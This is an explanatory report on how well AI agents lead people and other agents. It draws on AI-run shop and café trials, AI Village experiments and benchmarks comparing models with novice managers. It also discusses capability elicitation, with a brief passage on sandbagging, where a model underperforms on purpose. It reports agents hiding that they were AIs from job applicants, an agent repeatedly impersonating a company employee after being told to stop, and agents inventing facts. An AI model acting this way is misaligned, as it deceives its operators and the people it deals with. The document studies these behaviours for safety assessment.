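How much false claims hurt a leader depends on what the leader needs from people. A leader who needs a single payment from a stranger can be gone before the stranger checks the story, but one who needs the same ten helpers for six months has to keep their trust. An agent that forgets which of its claims are invented would struggle to keep that trust. To measure the effect, researchers would need to follow an agent's helpers long enough for the helpers to catch it in a false statement, then record who stayed.

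### An audience that already followed the project

The people who responded to the agents often knew about the Village already. According to Tekofsky, its viewers were the main donors in 2025 and often the customers and audience for later goals. Donations fell when fewer people were watching, even though the models had improved. The professors and charities, who had no such connection, hardly responded.

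The contrast is suggestive, but the requests differed too. Buying a sticker or giving $20 is much easier than recommending an unknown website to the people a charity serves. Busy professors and charities also ignore many emails from humans. A fair test would send the same request to followers of the Village and to people who had never heard of it, with a different link for each group.

Some of the agents' audience may have been new. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 98 subscribers to its Substack newsletter in a week in late 2025, and Sonnet 3.7 built its Twitter following from zero. But both could introduce themselves as agents from a public AI experiment, which gave people a reason to look. The totals don't show how many people would have followed an unknown person who posted the same things.

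An agent working secretly for a criminal could not use that attraction and would have to rely on a false identity, money or people who already shared its aim. These trials tested none of those methods, because the agents appeared openly as AIs, had no money to pay people and worked for harmless causes. Their poor results with strangers are therefore weak evidence that an agent with a budget, or with committed supporters to start from, would also fail to find helpers.

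## Agents as bosses of paid staff and of other agents

Andon Labs gave two agents, Luna and Mona, money to pay people, which the fundraisers in the AI Village had lacked. From April 2026, Luna ran Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, and Mona ran Andon Café in Stockholm. In May and June, AI Digest had agents in the Village train a leader and follow it on a software project. None of the three leaders had to rely on goodwill alone, because Luna and Mona could offer wages and the Village's agents had instructions to obey their leader.

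### Hiring for a shop and a café

Luna advertised jobs on Indeed and interviewed the applicants. It offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Fortune reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* reports three hires and quotes one who works part-time.

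Luna did not tell applicants that it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' post about the launch. When one applicant remarked that the interviewer's camera was off, however, Luna admitted that it was an AI and had no face. Felix Johnson, whom Luna hired, told NBC News that he had been wary because Indeed has a lot of AI scams. He left the interview impressed and "a little jarred".

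The agent also found painters on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's reporting on the shop.

In Stockholm, Andon Labs told Mona to try to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. *An AI Agent Runs This Experimental Swedish Café* reports that Mona then arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits, and advertised for staff on LinkedIn and Indeed. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Euronews (2026) that Mona interviewed candidates by phone and decided whom to hire. Mona also invited some candidates to in-person interviews, which it could not attend, according to Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe*.

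Mona offered one barista more than the candidate had asked for and agreed to raises that others requested by email before their first day, according to Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026). Another Andon Labs agent, Bengt, hired a man to assemble a gym and paid him ten times the minimum wage. When Andon Labs called him afterwards, he had already guessed from the voice that a bot had hired him, and he had no complaints about the job, according to *Towards a happy future with AI employers*.

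So the agents could find workers once they had money to offer. Overpaying is a weakness in a shop that is supposed to make a profit. But it does less to support an argument that agents lack the ability to cause harm, since someone who funds an agent for a harmful purpose may not mind overpaying.

### Who stood behind the boss

Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone, The Next Web reports. People at the company also handle personnel matters, such as a worker's pay when Luna cancels a shift, according to bzh.life.

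Accounts differ on how much Luna decided alone. Lukas Petersson told USA Today that the agent had full autonomy apart from signing the lease, but Moneywise, which quotes him, adds that Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, describes dozens of decisions a day, most made without human input. Luna writes that it turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or when it is unsure about strategy. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, especially since other agents at Andon Labs have made up colleagues and tools.

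The guarantee of pay protected the workers, but it also reduced Luna's power over them. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires said the job was the easiest he had ever had and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". In an interview relayed by Profile.ru's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, an employee said he found it repellent to work for an AI and was there because he needed a job.

### Every request for leave approved

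Luna at first scheduled too few people for the busy weekend hours, and changed this after talking to the team. Later scheduling problems came mostly from agreeing to staff requests. By Huxiu's count, Luna and Mona received 26 requests for time off between them and approved them all.

One of Luna's employees asked for the next day off to attend a friend's graduation. Luna asked the others whether they could cover the shift, but nobody could. The employee thought it would be better to work after all, but Luna insisted on the day off, and the shop stayed closed that day.

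Another employee wanted to save for a car and asked to work every day in May. Luna asked a few questions and agreed, although the request conflicted with the employee's interest. According to Huxiu, local law forbids working seven days in a row, and Luna withdrew its approval only after people at Andon Labs stepped in.

Luna's staff arrived late 27 times during the period Huxiu describes, and Luna never sent a formal warning. In one case a worker said they would be half an hour late, and Luna told them to take it easy and get there safely. The worker sent no further messages and opened the shop about an hour and a half late.

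Some of this leniency might help a leader of volunteers, because volunteers would probably not stay long under a strict leader. In a shop with a few employees, it meant customers could not rely on the opening hours.

### How Luna came to fire someone

Under the employee handbook that Luna finished writing six days before hiring anyone, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One worker later arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recorded only six of these late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarizes an article in The Decoder. The worker once opened the shop 68 minutes late when nobody else was on duty, bought himself snacks with the company card and left the shop floor without permission.

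By then the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, according to a 14 August post by Andon Labs quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened but on Claude Opus 4.8 when it finally acted, according to the company's announcement in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*.

An Andon Labs employee started the process by telling Luna to find and read the handbook. Luna noticed the pattern of late arrivals and recommended a formal warning, as its rules required. The employee replied that people had already held several formal talks with the worker in person. He said that the worker was constantly late and that something seemed to go wrong on every shift, and he asked Luna to consider whether the shop was the right place for the worker. Luna then recommended ending the worker's employment. People at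 Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Profile.ru reports that Petersson admitted this was a leading question. Andon Labs also described the firing as a single event and said it had to remind Luna to act. Even so, the company wrote that it had not been sure current models would make such a decision.

The exchange is better evidence about Luna's memory than about its willingness to dismiss a worker. Luna applied the rule correctly once it had the handbook in front of it. Andon Labs could probably have avoided months of confusion by putting the handbook among the notes Luna reads every day, or by having software count late arrivals. But Luna went from a warning to a dismissal only after a person had hinted at the answer. To test whether Luna was weighing the evidence or agreeing with its supervisor, Andon Labs could have given it the same record and hinted that the worker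 deserved another chance.

*Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that Andon Labs replayed the case with seven models and announced that most would have done the same as Luna. If the replay kept the leading question, agreement among the models would mainly show that they all respond to leading questions.

The company ran a similar test of hiring. Luna had leaned towards hiring an applicant who had a muddled CV and had missed an interview. In 21 simulated trials, two-thirds of the models took the muddled CV as a sign of broad experience, Huxiu reports. The leniency is therefore unlikely to result only from Luna's particular history.

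Luna's softness is also unlikely to be permanent. Petersson expects AI managers to improve as developers train them on specialized data, and he pointed out that developers increasingly train models to be more ruthless and to pursue goals. Further training could remove the softness, so it would be risky for a developer to rely on it as evidence of safety.

### Groceries nobody needed

Mona's most visible problem was ordering. In the first week it bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas explained that they couldn't cook them, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches because fresh ones kept spoiling. These examples come from Andon Labs' own post, which Willison (2026) quotes. Fresh Cup reports that Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for two employees.

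The baristas put the surplus on a shelf where customers could see it. One of them, Kajetan Grzelczak, told Euronews he had made this wall of shame as a present for Mona. The baristas could see the kitchen and Mona could not, so they caught mistakes it had no way of noticing. But they had little effect on the next order if nobody consulted them before Mona placed it.

Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which goes against Swedish workplace norms. According to Fresh Cup, it also impersonated an Andon Labs employee while applying for a licence to serve alcohol, and did so again after being told to stop. This is a more worrying mistake than the eggs because Mona repeated a deception that its own operators had an interest in ending. At Anthropic's office shop, by contrast, one remark from an employee was enough to stop an unauthorized job offer.

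### The accounts

Neither business had made a profit by the latest reports. Andon Market had lost about $13,000 by late April, when Luna calculated that the store needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. The store's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV. SFGATE sent a visitor in September, whose report appeared on Slashdot as *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), with "No Customers" in the headline.

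Andon Labs blames the losses partly on Luna's lenient management and limited business sense, but a strict manager would have had to pay the same rent. Rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, and the shop's balance fell by $38,814. Opening on time would not have helped much if few people wanted the candles and board games.

The café had less than a quarter of its budget of about $21,000 left by 11 May, less than a month after opening, according to AP's *The barista is human* (2026). New cafés spend heavily before they have regular customers, so this is little evidence of how Mona led its staff. Better evidence would be records of who quit, how often baristas had to correct an order, and how long instructions took to carry out.

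### A leader trained on 22 examples

The AI Village's experiment used a team made up only of AI agents. On 26 May 2026, AI Digest asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 to fine-tune a new agent that would choose their next project and direct their work. They could keep the new agent only if all four agreed.

The agents' plans for their leader were modest. GPT-5.5 described it as a manager whose job was to delegate, with no vision of its own. Opus proposed using a very small model and wrote ten sample situations with ideal responses, such as being kind to an agent that had not answered for four hours. The agents added 25 examples from the Village's history, making 35 in total. *AIs finetune their own leader*, a post by AI Village's staff, notes that even simple changes in behavior usually take hundreds or thousands of examples.

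Their tenth attempt, built on the small model Qwen3-8B, got as far as running in the Village. It considered greeting itself and sent a chat message, but could not use any other tool. According to AI Digest's *Finetune your leader!* (2026), a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that may contain errors, it wrote commands as ordinary text and then got stuck complaining about them. On the third day, staff told the agents to stop using tiny models and start from the most capable one they could fine-tune, Kimi K2.6.

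The agents then gave Kimi a prompt describing the leader they wanted, collected its replies, and trained a copy of Kimi on them. This is a form of *self-distillation*, in which training on a model's prompted answers makes it behave the same way without the prompt. Their 22 distinct examples may be enough to teach a style, but the staff doubted whether training on them worked better than including them in the leader's instructions.

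Claude Opus 4.8, which joined on the third day, found that the candidate leader models kept filling their messages with placeholders because nobody had told them the current goal. The team had blamed the training data. When Opus 4.8 added one line stating the goal, a candidate's score on the team's own test rose from 0.793 to 0.927. The team had mistaken a missing instruction for a lack of ability, an error that elicitation is supposed to prevent.

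The chosen leader began by opening the Village's website, which shows each agent's screen live, so each new screenshot contained the leader's thoughts about the previous one. It stayed in this loop until it closed the page. The staff thought fine-tuning was probably not the cause, because the ordinary Kimi had shown milder signs of the same confusion. Once out of the loop, the leader proposed a toolkit for agents that work together, assigned the parts, and had a working version by the end of the day.

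### Five days under the new boss

The main trial ran from 1 to 5 June, with Opus 4.8 in place of Opus 4.7. The leader soon announced Village Pulse, a dashboard of statistics about the Village, such as how many messages agents sent and who talked to whom. The leader assigned the command-line interface to Kimi, the calculations to Opus and the web pages to GPT-5.5. A first version was running on live data 17 minutes after the announcement, according to the times in AI Digest's *Follow your leader!* (2026).

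In that week's 20 working hours, the agents made more than 50 sets of changes. By the end, their automated tests ran every line of the code and passed. Such tests can miss mistakes in what a program is meant to measure, and these missed one. Nobody had set the dashboard to exclude people, so it listed Adam, an AI Digest staff member, as a highly competitive model. The staff judged that the finished dashboard worked and looked roughly correct.

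On the last day, the leader ran seven rounds of checks on its team, with orders such as "NO pausing, NO searching, NO standing by." The followers had been told to obey, but Opus 4.8 paused repeatedly, and Gemini kept searching the chat history for instructions after finishing a task instead of looking for something useful to do.

The four followers could have replaced the leader by a unanimous vote, but they never called one and praised the leader to the end. AI Village suggests that the leader kept them too busy to reflect. AI Digest had encouraged this by telling the leader to make sure that nobody switched to waiting and telling the others to follow instructions, so their loyalty is little evidence that the leader deserved it.

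When asked separately what makes a good leader, fresh copies of Gemini and GPT-5.5 both argued against micromanagement, but the agents in the Village had built a micromanager. The Village agents may have lost their better ideas over dozens of hours of work, or may simply have wanted to finish the assignment quickly. A single run isn't enough to tell which.

It is also unclear how much the leader contributed. When it ran out of credits for a while on the last day, the others kept reviewing and testing each other's work. AI Digest could measure the leader's effect by running the same week several times with the fine-tuned Kimi, with an ordinary Kimi given the same guidelines, and with no leader.

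A comparable experiment with paid staff would randomly assign similar teams to an agent or a human manager. Both managers would give instructions through the same chat program, and the researchers would count late arrivals, resignations and finished work. Andon Labs' replay of the firing held the situation constant while changing the model. This is a useful control for comparing managers' decisions, but no employee was subject to the replayed decisions, so the test couldn't measure their effect on staff.

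### Wages, obedience and goodwill

Wages can get people to work for a boss they don't respect. Luna's staff had an income to protect, and the shop could advertise again if someone left. So a trial with paid staff tests whether an agent can recruit, plan shifts, give clear instructions and hold people to a standard, but it only partly tests whether the agent can keep them committed. Because of Andon Labs' guarantee, Luna also had less power over its workers than an agent that controlled their pay would have. However, an agent hiring secretly for a crime would struggle to convince anyone that they would be paid.

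An agent can gain authority over other agents more easily than over people, because developers can make more copies of a follower and instruct them all to cooperate. The leader mainly has to divide the work, assign it and check the results. Its followers may stop working or misunderstand instructions, but they don't resign over an insulting message or report what they have heard to the police. Such a team is useful for writing software or running an online fraud, but of little use for physical tasks such as moving a package.

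Volunteers can leave at any time. Larissa Schiavo, for example, could have stayed home when the agents didn't answer her emails before the Village's first public event. A leader who needs volunteers for months has to give them reasons to return, notice when they are losing interest, and admit mistakes before they give up. The trials with volunteers have so far come closest to testing every part of leadership ability, but none lasted long enough to test commitment properly.

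A developer who claims that a model lacks leadership ability needs evidence about each kind of authority that could be used to cause the harm in question. A model that fails with volunteers might still be able to pay a courier, and one that fails to discipline shop staff might still be able to direct copies of itself. The agents running the shop and the café both found people and put them to work, which is already evidence against the claim for ordinary paid work. The developer would need some other reason to think that the model would fail when the work was criminal.

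## How the failures compare with those of novice human managers

Nobody gave a group of novice managers the same work as the agents in the shops, appeals and events of 2025. The only person who attempted any of it played Vending-Bench once. It is therefore unknown whether a beginner would have lost less money than Claudius did with the office fridge or, without a budget, brought more than 23 people to a park. In 2026, the San Francisco shop, the café and the second public event had no human comparison either. But several newer simulations and experiments include people, some of them beginners.

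### Six beginners run a football club

The closest thing to a group of novice managers is the six people who played a football simulation by the company AnalogyAI. In *FM-Bench*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had these six people and 15 models each run an invented club for 20 simulated years. The manager buys and sells players, negotiates contracts, picks the team and answers to a board. The software pauses 340 to 400 times for decisions. If the board fires the manager or the club becomes insolvent, the manager can restart up to three times, but restarting lowers the final score.

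None of the six people had played before. Four used up their restarts and were eliminated after 8 to 12 years, with scores between −3.78 and 5.39. The other two completed all 20 years without a restart and scored 59.95 and 74.64. Every model completed the 20 years in all three runs, and the models' average scores ranged from 36.90 to 90.94. The highest human score beat the averages of only three models.

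These results suggest that beginners often collapse, though one might have expected them to do modestly but rarely collapse. But with four failures among only six people, the true failure rate for such beginners could plausibly lie anywhere between 22% and 96%. The players' effort also varied widely. The best player spent ten hours on the game, while two of those who failed spent two hours or less. Restarts could keep the models going after a failure, so those that finished had not always avoided one. The board fired one small model in every run.

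### Experienced people, students and volunteers

People with relevant experience have done better against the models. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 11 models in charge of a simulated lending company's finances for 11 years. Five ran out of money in every run. Two senior finance professionals kept the company solvent throughout and reached an average score of $152.2 million, nearly twice the best model's $78.8 million. They may be the same two experts who checked the simulator's accounts, since their years of experience match. If so, they had the advantage of already knowing how the simulator worked.

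The gap was much smaller in a simulated clothes shop by the company AfterQuery. For *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) recruited 11 people who reported e-commerce experience. The recruits averaged 0.708 on a score that combines profit with reliable service, and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 0.700. The recruits sent out more orders on time and handled more returns, while the model made slightly more money.

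Students did worse than recent models in the Beer Game, a classroom exercise about supply chains. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much beer to order, without talking to one another. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with more than 100 students who played under the same conditions. Average costs were 33% lower with GPT-5 mini than with the students, and 77% lower with Qwen-3 4B. Experienced managers might not have done much better than the students, because earlier research on the game found similar results for both.

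Only one of these comparisons gave people and a model the same job of leading other people. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave online groups of five people ten minutes to choose the best of three invented cities for a sports event. Each member knew only some of the facts. An untrained person led the discussion in 70 groups, and GPT-4o led it in another 70 with the same core instructions. The groups led by GPT-4o brought up about 2.5 more of the 30 facts than those led by a person. They chose the best city 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the human-led groups, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

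| Study | People | Task | Result for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vending-Bench* | One person new to the task | Vending machine | Behind two models, ahead of seven |
| Wang and colleagues | Six first-time players | Football club | Four failed; the best beat three of 15 models |
| Long and colleagues | More than 100 students | Supply chain | Higher average costs than recent models |
| Alsobay and colleagues | 70 untrained facilitators | Group discussion | Fewer facts shared; no clear difference in decisions |
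| Raghuvanshi and colleagues | 11 people with reported experience | Online clothes shop | Slightly ahead of the best model |
| Han and colleagues | Two senior professionals | Company finances | Nearly twice the best model's score |

Beginners mostly did worse than the better models, and experienced people did as well as those models or better. The tasks and models differ too much to attribute this to experience alone. Still, these studies offer little support for the claim that agents manage worse than novices. Support would have to come from tasks the studies leave out, such as recruiting people and keeping them committed for months.

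### Mistakes that beginners also make

Some of the agents' mistakes are also made by human beginners, others are rare among people, and a few come from the tools. This classification relies on single incidents and human players' reports, because scores do not show whether agents and people fail in the same way and nobody has counted how often novice managers make each kind of mistake.

Bad pricing is a mistake the agents share with novice managers. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. In the football simulation, one human beginner made offers so low that sellers became angry and charged more later. The models also negotiated badly, needing a median of 30 offers for each player they signed, compared with one for a script that could see the lowest price a seller would accept.

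Beginners also overlook delayed effects. One football manager released some weak, cheap players to shorten a long list, then found that the club needed them when its best players got tired or injured. Another clicked through the early decisions because nothing bad happened at first, and the losses came seasons later. In the Beer Game, many people forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received, and Long and colleagues found that the agents made the same mistake.

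Agents and novice managers also share a weakness in following up with people. The agents in the AI Village sent only eight emails to venues in 26 days, as a timid beginner might. Among the human facilitators in the group discussions, 23% never addressed any member directly. GPT-4o addressed individual members in every group, for example by telling one that the group hadn't heard from them yet. This was partly because the software made it send a message every 90 seconds, while people had to decide when to speak. A timer that prompts an agent to send messages may therefore be enough to make it follow up more often.

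Other mistakes look typical of beginners, but the evidence is weaker. Luna approved every request for time off, and agents in the Village once planned a scavenger hunt across 24 time zones. A new manager who wants to be liked, or who prefers planning to phoning strangers, might make similar mistakes, but none of these studies put a person in charge of staff who kept asking for days off, or of a shop whose customers forged board minutes. Survival rates for new firms would not provide the missing comparison, because they combine the results of new and experienced owners and depend on rent and location as well as on management.

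A beginner and an agent may also make the same mistake but differ in how long it lasts. The person who had released too many footballers changed the policy for the rest of the run. Claudius soon abandoned its plan to abolish discounts. Similarly, in a version of the football simulation where the models competed in one league, Claude Opus 4.8 noted in the tenth year that it should spend its idle cash on better players, and in the nineteenth that it should turn its reserves into young players. It still finished with about 2,100 million credits unspent.

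### Mistakes that people seldom make

The agents in the Village spent four days looking for a mailing list that o3 had made up. A human organizer might lie about having such a list, but would know it was a lie and would not search for the names. Few human shopkeepers would make the mistakes of the agents that promised to deliver snacks in person, despite having no body, or reported a $2 daily fee to the FBI.

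Some agents stopped managing. In the finance simulation, GPT-5.4 explored in the first month, then took no action in 99.1% of months. Its company ran out of money after 43 months on average. People can also put little effort into a simulation, like the football manager who clicked through the early decisions, but someone whose job depended on the company would probably notice the shrinking balance.

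Such mistakes are hard on helpers because they are unexpected. A volunteer who knows that the organizer is forgetful can send a reminder, but is unlikely to check whether the organizer's mailing list exists.

False memories may be getting rarer. Wang and colleagues used a language model to check the notes that 15 models kept during the first seven years of the shared league. It found no invented players or finances, and no model that had lost track of its place in the table, though it may have missed some errors. However, the software showed each manager the club's current position, cash and injuries at every decision, so a false memory was unlikely to last. The agents in the Village got no such summary of their sign-ups. The improvement may therefore come from better models or from better records.

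### Mistakes that come from the tools

An agent that clicks the wrong button or cannot phone a library has not shown poor judgment, because a person with the same tools would also have trouble. The experienced shopkeepers in StoreBench scored lower than a simple scripted strategy, perhaps partly because they had to use the agents' tools instead of their usual shop software.

A helper can't always tell why an agent failed. The agents didn't answer Larissa Schiavo's emails before the park event because they were offline, though their silence looks like a beginner neglecting a volunteer. They could still have told her when they would next be available, so their tools were not the only cause.

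Researchers can compare agents with novice human managers in two ways. They can give people the same tools and working hours as the agent, which compares the quality of their decisions. Or they can let each work with whatever tools and hours suit them, which compares what each can get done. The second comparison matters more for safety, because someone using an agent to cause harm would have no reason to withhold useful tools from it, such as a phone.

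### A good average can hide a collapse

Suppose ten beginners each run a shop for a year and end up with about $1,000. An agent runs the same shop ten times and ends up with $2,000 in eight runs and nothing in the other two. The agent's average is $1,600, but an owner who cannot afford to lose everything might still choose a beginner. Someone who needed $1,500 to carry out a crime would choose the agent, because it reaches that amount in eight runs out of ten and the beginners never do. With two independent attempts, the agent's chance of reaching it at least once rises to 96%.

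These numbers are invented, but real results can vary as widely. In 30 identical Beer Games, teams running on GPT-5 mini had average costs of 3,927, but their worst game cost 8,644. Their average was 33% below the students', so the students must have averaged about 5,900. The agents' worst game cost almost 50% more than that. The students' average does not show how bad their worst games were, so it cannot show which group was more reliable.

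Long and colleagues checked whether the variation came from occasional unlucky answers. They asked the model for each order 10 times, then 100 times, and used the most common answer. Results still varied widely between games, which suggests the model had no stable rule for ordering. Its orders varied more at each step from the retailer up to the factory, and more as the weeks went on. An agent that directs other agents could have the same problem if each of them reacts to the previous one's mistake.

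People can also be less consistent than agents. In the clothes shop, people had a slightly higher average than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but reached the pass mark less often, in 39% of cases compared with 49%. This result and the four failed football managers make it doubtful that beginners are generally steadier than agents. An inability argument needs an estimate of the chance that an agent reaches the danger threshold, including over repeated attempts, which a comparison of averages does not provide.

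### Measuring leaders by moving them between teams

Most of these studies measure profit or cost, which depend on more than leadership. A leader can also look good because of a strong team. To separate the leader's effect from the team's, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, randomly assigned each of 249 people to lead six different teams. A leader might get one good team by luck, but a leader whose teams consistently do well is probably contributing to their results.

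Each team of a leader and three followers had to solve a puzzle, such as finding out why a machine had broken down. Everyone held some clues that the others lacked. The followers could talk only to the leader, who had to question them, combine the clues and decide how likely each of five answers was.

Some people would do well simply because they type fast or are good at puzzles. Weidmann and colleagues therefore tested the leaders alone beforehand and used the results to predict how their teams would score. The rest of the leader's contribution is the average gap between the real and predicted scores:

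leadership effect = average of (team's score − score predicted from the leader's own skills)

A leader one standard deviation better than average raised the team's score by about 0.65 standard deviations in total, and by about 0.55 after this adjustment. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, while those one standard deviation below solved 10%. Better leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams, but the total amount they talked made no difference.

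The same 249 people also led six teams whose followers were GPT-4o. Their scores with human and AI followers correlated at 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for noise in both measurements. Controlling for the leaders' own skills lowered the corrected correlation to 0.69. The test with AI followers cost $23 per participant, compared with $114 for the one with human followers. Cheap tests could also be useful for training managers, since most leaders get no formal training and researchers rarely check whether existing training works.

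### How the test could place an agent on a human scale

In this experiment, people led the models. Researchers could reverse the roles by having an agent lead some of the human teams, with randomly assigned followers and the same puzzles and time limit. Its average score would show where it ranks among the 249 people. If leadership skill follows a bell curve, an agent one standard deviation above the human average would lead better than about 84% of them.

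Six teams would be too few for a precise answer. If leaders account for 0.65 standard deviations of the differences between teams, as the results suggest, the remaining variation is about 0.76 standard deviations per team. The average over six teams would have a standard error of about 0.31, nearly half the difference between an average leader and a good one. Copies of an agent could lead 60 teams at the same time, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.10.

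The adjustment for typing speed and puzzle-solving would need care, because a model writes faster than any human and a formula fitted to people may predict its teams' scores badly. For a safety assessment, the unadjusted score is more relevant, since a team's success matters even if it comes from its leader's speed.

The correlation of 0.81 has been shown only for human leaders, so researchers can't yet save money by testing agents with AI followers instead of people. An agent might do unusually well with AI followers that express themselves as it does, or unusually badly because they share its blind spots, as Claudius and its CEO did. A leader's positive tone was also linked much less strongly to success with AI followers than with human ones. Before relying on AI followers, researchers would have to let several models lead both human and AI teams and check that the two tests rank the models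 in the same order.

Even the version with human followers needs checking against leadership outside the laboratory, which Weidmann and colleagues call a crucial next step. The followers had agreed to take part before they met their leader, who didn't have to recruit them, re-engage any who became discouraged or get them to return the following month. A good score would show that an agent can get information from willing people and use it, which is only part of leadership ability.

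### What a sound comparison needs

Sample size matters most when a study measures how often managers collapse. If 10% of novices and 30% of agent runs collapse, a study needs about 62 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nobody is likely to pay for the 124 public events this would require. Simulations and short group tasks are better for measuring rare failures, and a few field trials can then show whether the same failures occur in real settings.

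The choice of which people and results to count can bias the comparison. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which compares people and agents on unfamiliar games, recruited 21 to 30 students per game and then selected the top one, three and five players, so its human scores reflect good players rather than typical beginners. In the clothes shop, people could retry a task once and contributed one selected result, while each model's score was an average of three attempts. If the better attempt counted and a player's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.05, choosing the better of two would add about 0.03 on average, more than three times the people's lead over the best model.

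A fair comparison also needs novices who have a reason to try. Comparing a model set up to perform at its best with people who make little effort would overstate the model's relative ability. The students in *Learn2Play Bench* were paid to take part, with a bonus for the highest scores, but the facilitators in the group discussions got a flat $3.75 whether their group chose well or badly.

Equal time can mean several things. Raghuvanshi and colleagues limited the number of actions rather than the minutes, so a fast model gained nothing from its speed, and they gave people up to 12 hours per task. For a real event, giving both the same number of calendar days would be fairer, because strangers take days to answer an email no matter who sent it. If an agent can write to 200 strangers in the first hour, the comparison should include that advantage.

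Many of Claudius's customers tried to trick it because it was an AI, so helpers should not know whether their leader is a person or an AI. In the group discussions, members knew which kind of facilitator they had. Researchers could hide this without lying by telling every team that its leader may be either and keeping all contact in writing. At the end, they could ask members to guess which kind of leader they had. They could also tell another set of teams the truth from the start to see how much knowing changes their behavior.

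Readers can judge such a study only if it reports these choices. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of people, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks for any differences between the human test and the AI test. A report on novice managers should add how many gave up or failed, since an average over those who finished would leave them out.

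## How much of the models' ability the trials drew out

The third premise of the inability argument is that the trials drew out nearly all of the models' ability. Organizations that test models for dangerous abilities have published procedures for drawing out a model's full ability, and these require far more than anyone tried in the shops, events and appeals.

### What serious elicitation involves

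*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed ways of improving a model after its main training, such as fine-tuning it to use a web browser. Matching the gain from most of these methods would have taken more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and for some, more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

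Newer tests show that scaffolds still make a large difference. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing and file reading. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds. That figure excludes runs interrupted by a software bug, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of simulated office work, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 17% of tasks in its maker's standard scaffold. With added skills and a general prompt, it completed 63%, and the top five models were within 10 points of one another.

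METR (2024), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote guidelines for measuring what a model could do with moderate extra effort. Under these guidelines, evaluators fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold they have. If several versions exist, they use the one that scores highest. They make their improvements on one set of tasks and measure the result on another.

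They also read the record of each failed run and sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- A *spurious* failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, such as adding a missing fact to the prompt. The evaluators fix it and run the task again, or count the run as a success.
- A *real* failure has no obvious fix. An agent that forgets its goal is an example. The evaluators try to reduce such failures beforehand, but accept those that appear in the final test.
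- A *tradeoff* has a fix that helps on this task but could do harm on others. For instance, an agent told to check every step may run out of budget. The evaluators can either fix it during the test or try to solve it beforehand.

METR based these categories on its experience and had not confirmed them by experiment. At the end of the process, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* estimates that a small, experienced team could complete the process within a month. Backlund and Petersson built the first version of the office shop in about three days.

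*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), has a similar checklist. It also recommends generating several answers and choosing the best, or having copies of a model criticize each other's work. It relates the amount of elicitation to the attacker being considered, because criminals differ in technical skill and in how much computing power they can afford. A trial with little elicitation might therefore indicate what a lone amateur could do with a model, but not what a well-funded group could do.

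Evaluators can also stop a run too early. According to AISI, a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One of its simulated cyberattacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens. On software tasks, success rates rose by about 25% when the budget increased from one million to ten million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Working hours can similarly limit an agent that leads people. The agents in the AI Village had at most 40 hours to find a venue in 2025, and they were offline when Larissa Schiavo's questions arrived.

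### Checking whether a model holds back

A model might also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists sandbagging among the reasons a test may understate a model's ability. A model may also avoid tasks that look harmful, or imitate a person when another method would suit it better.

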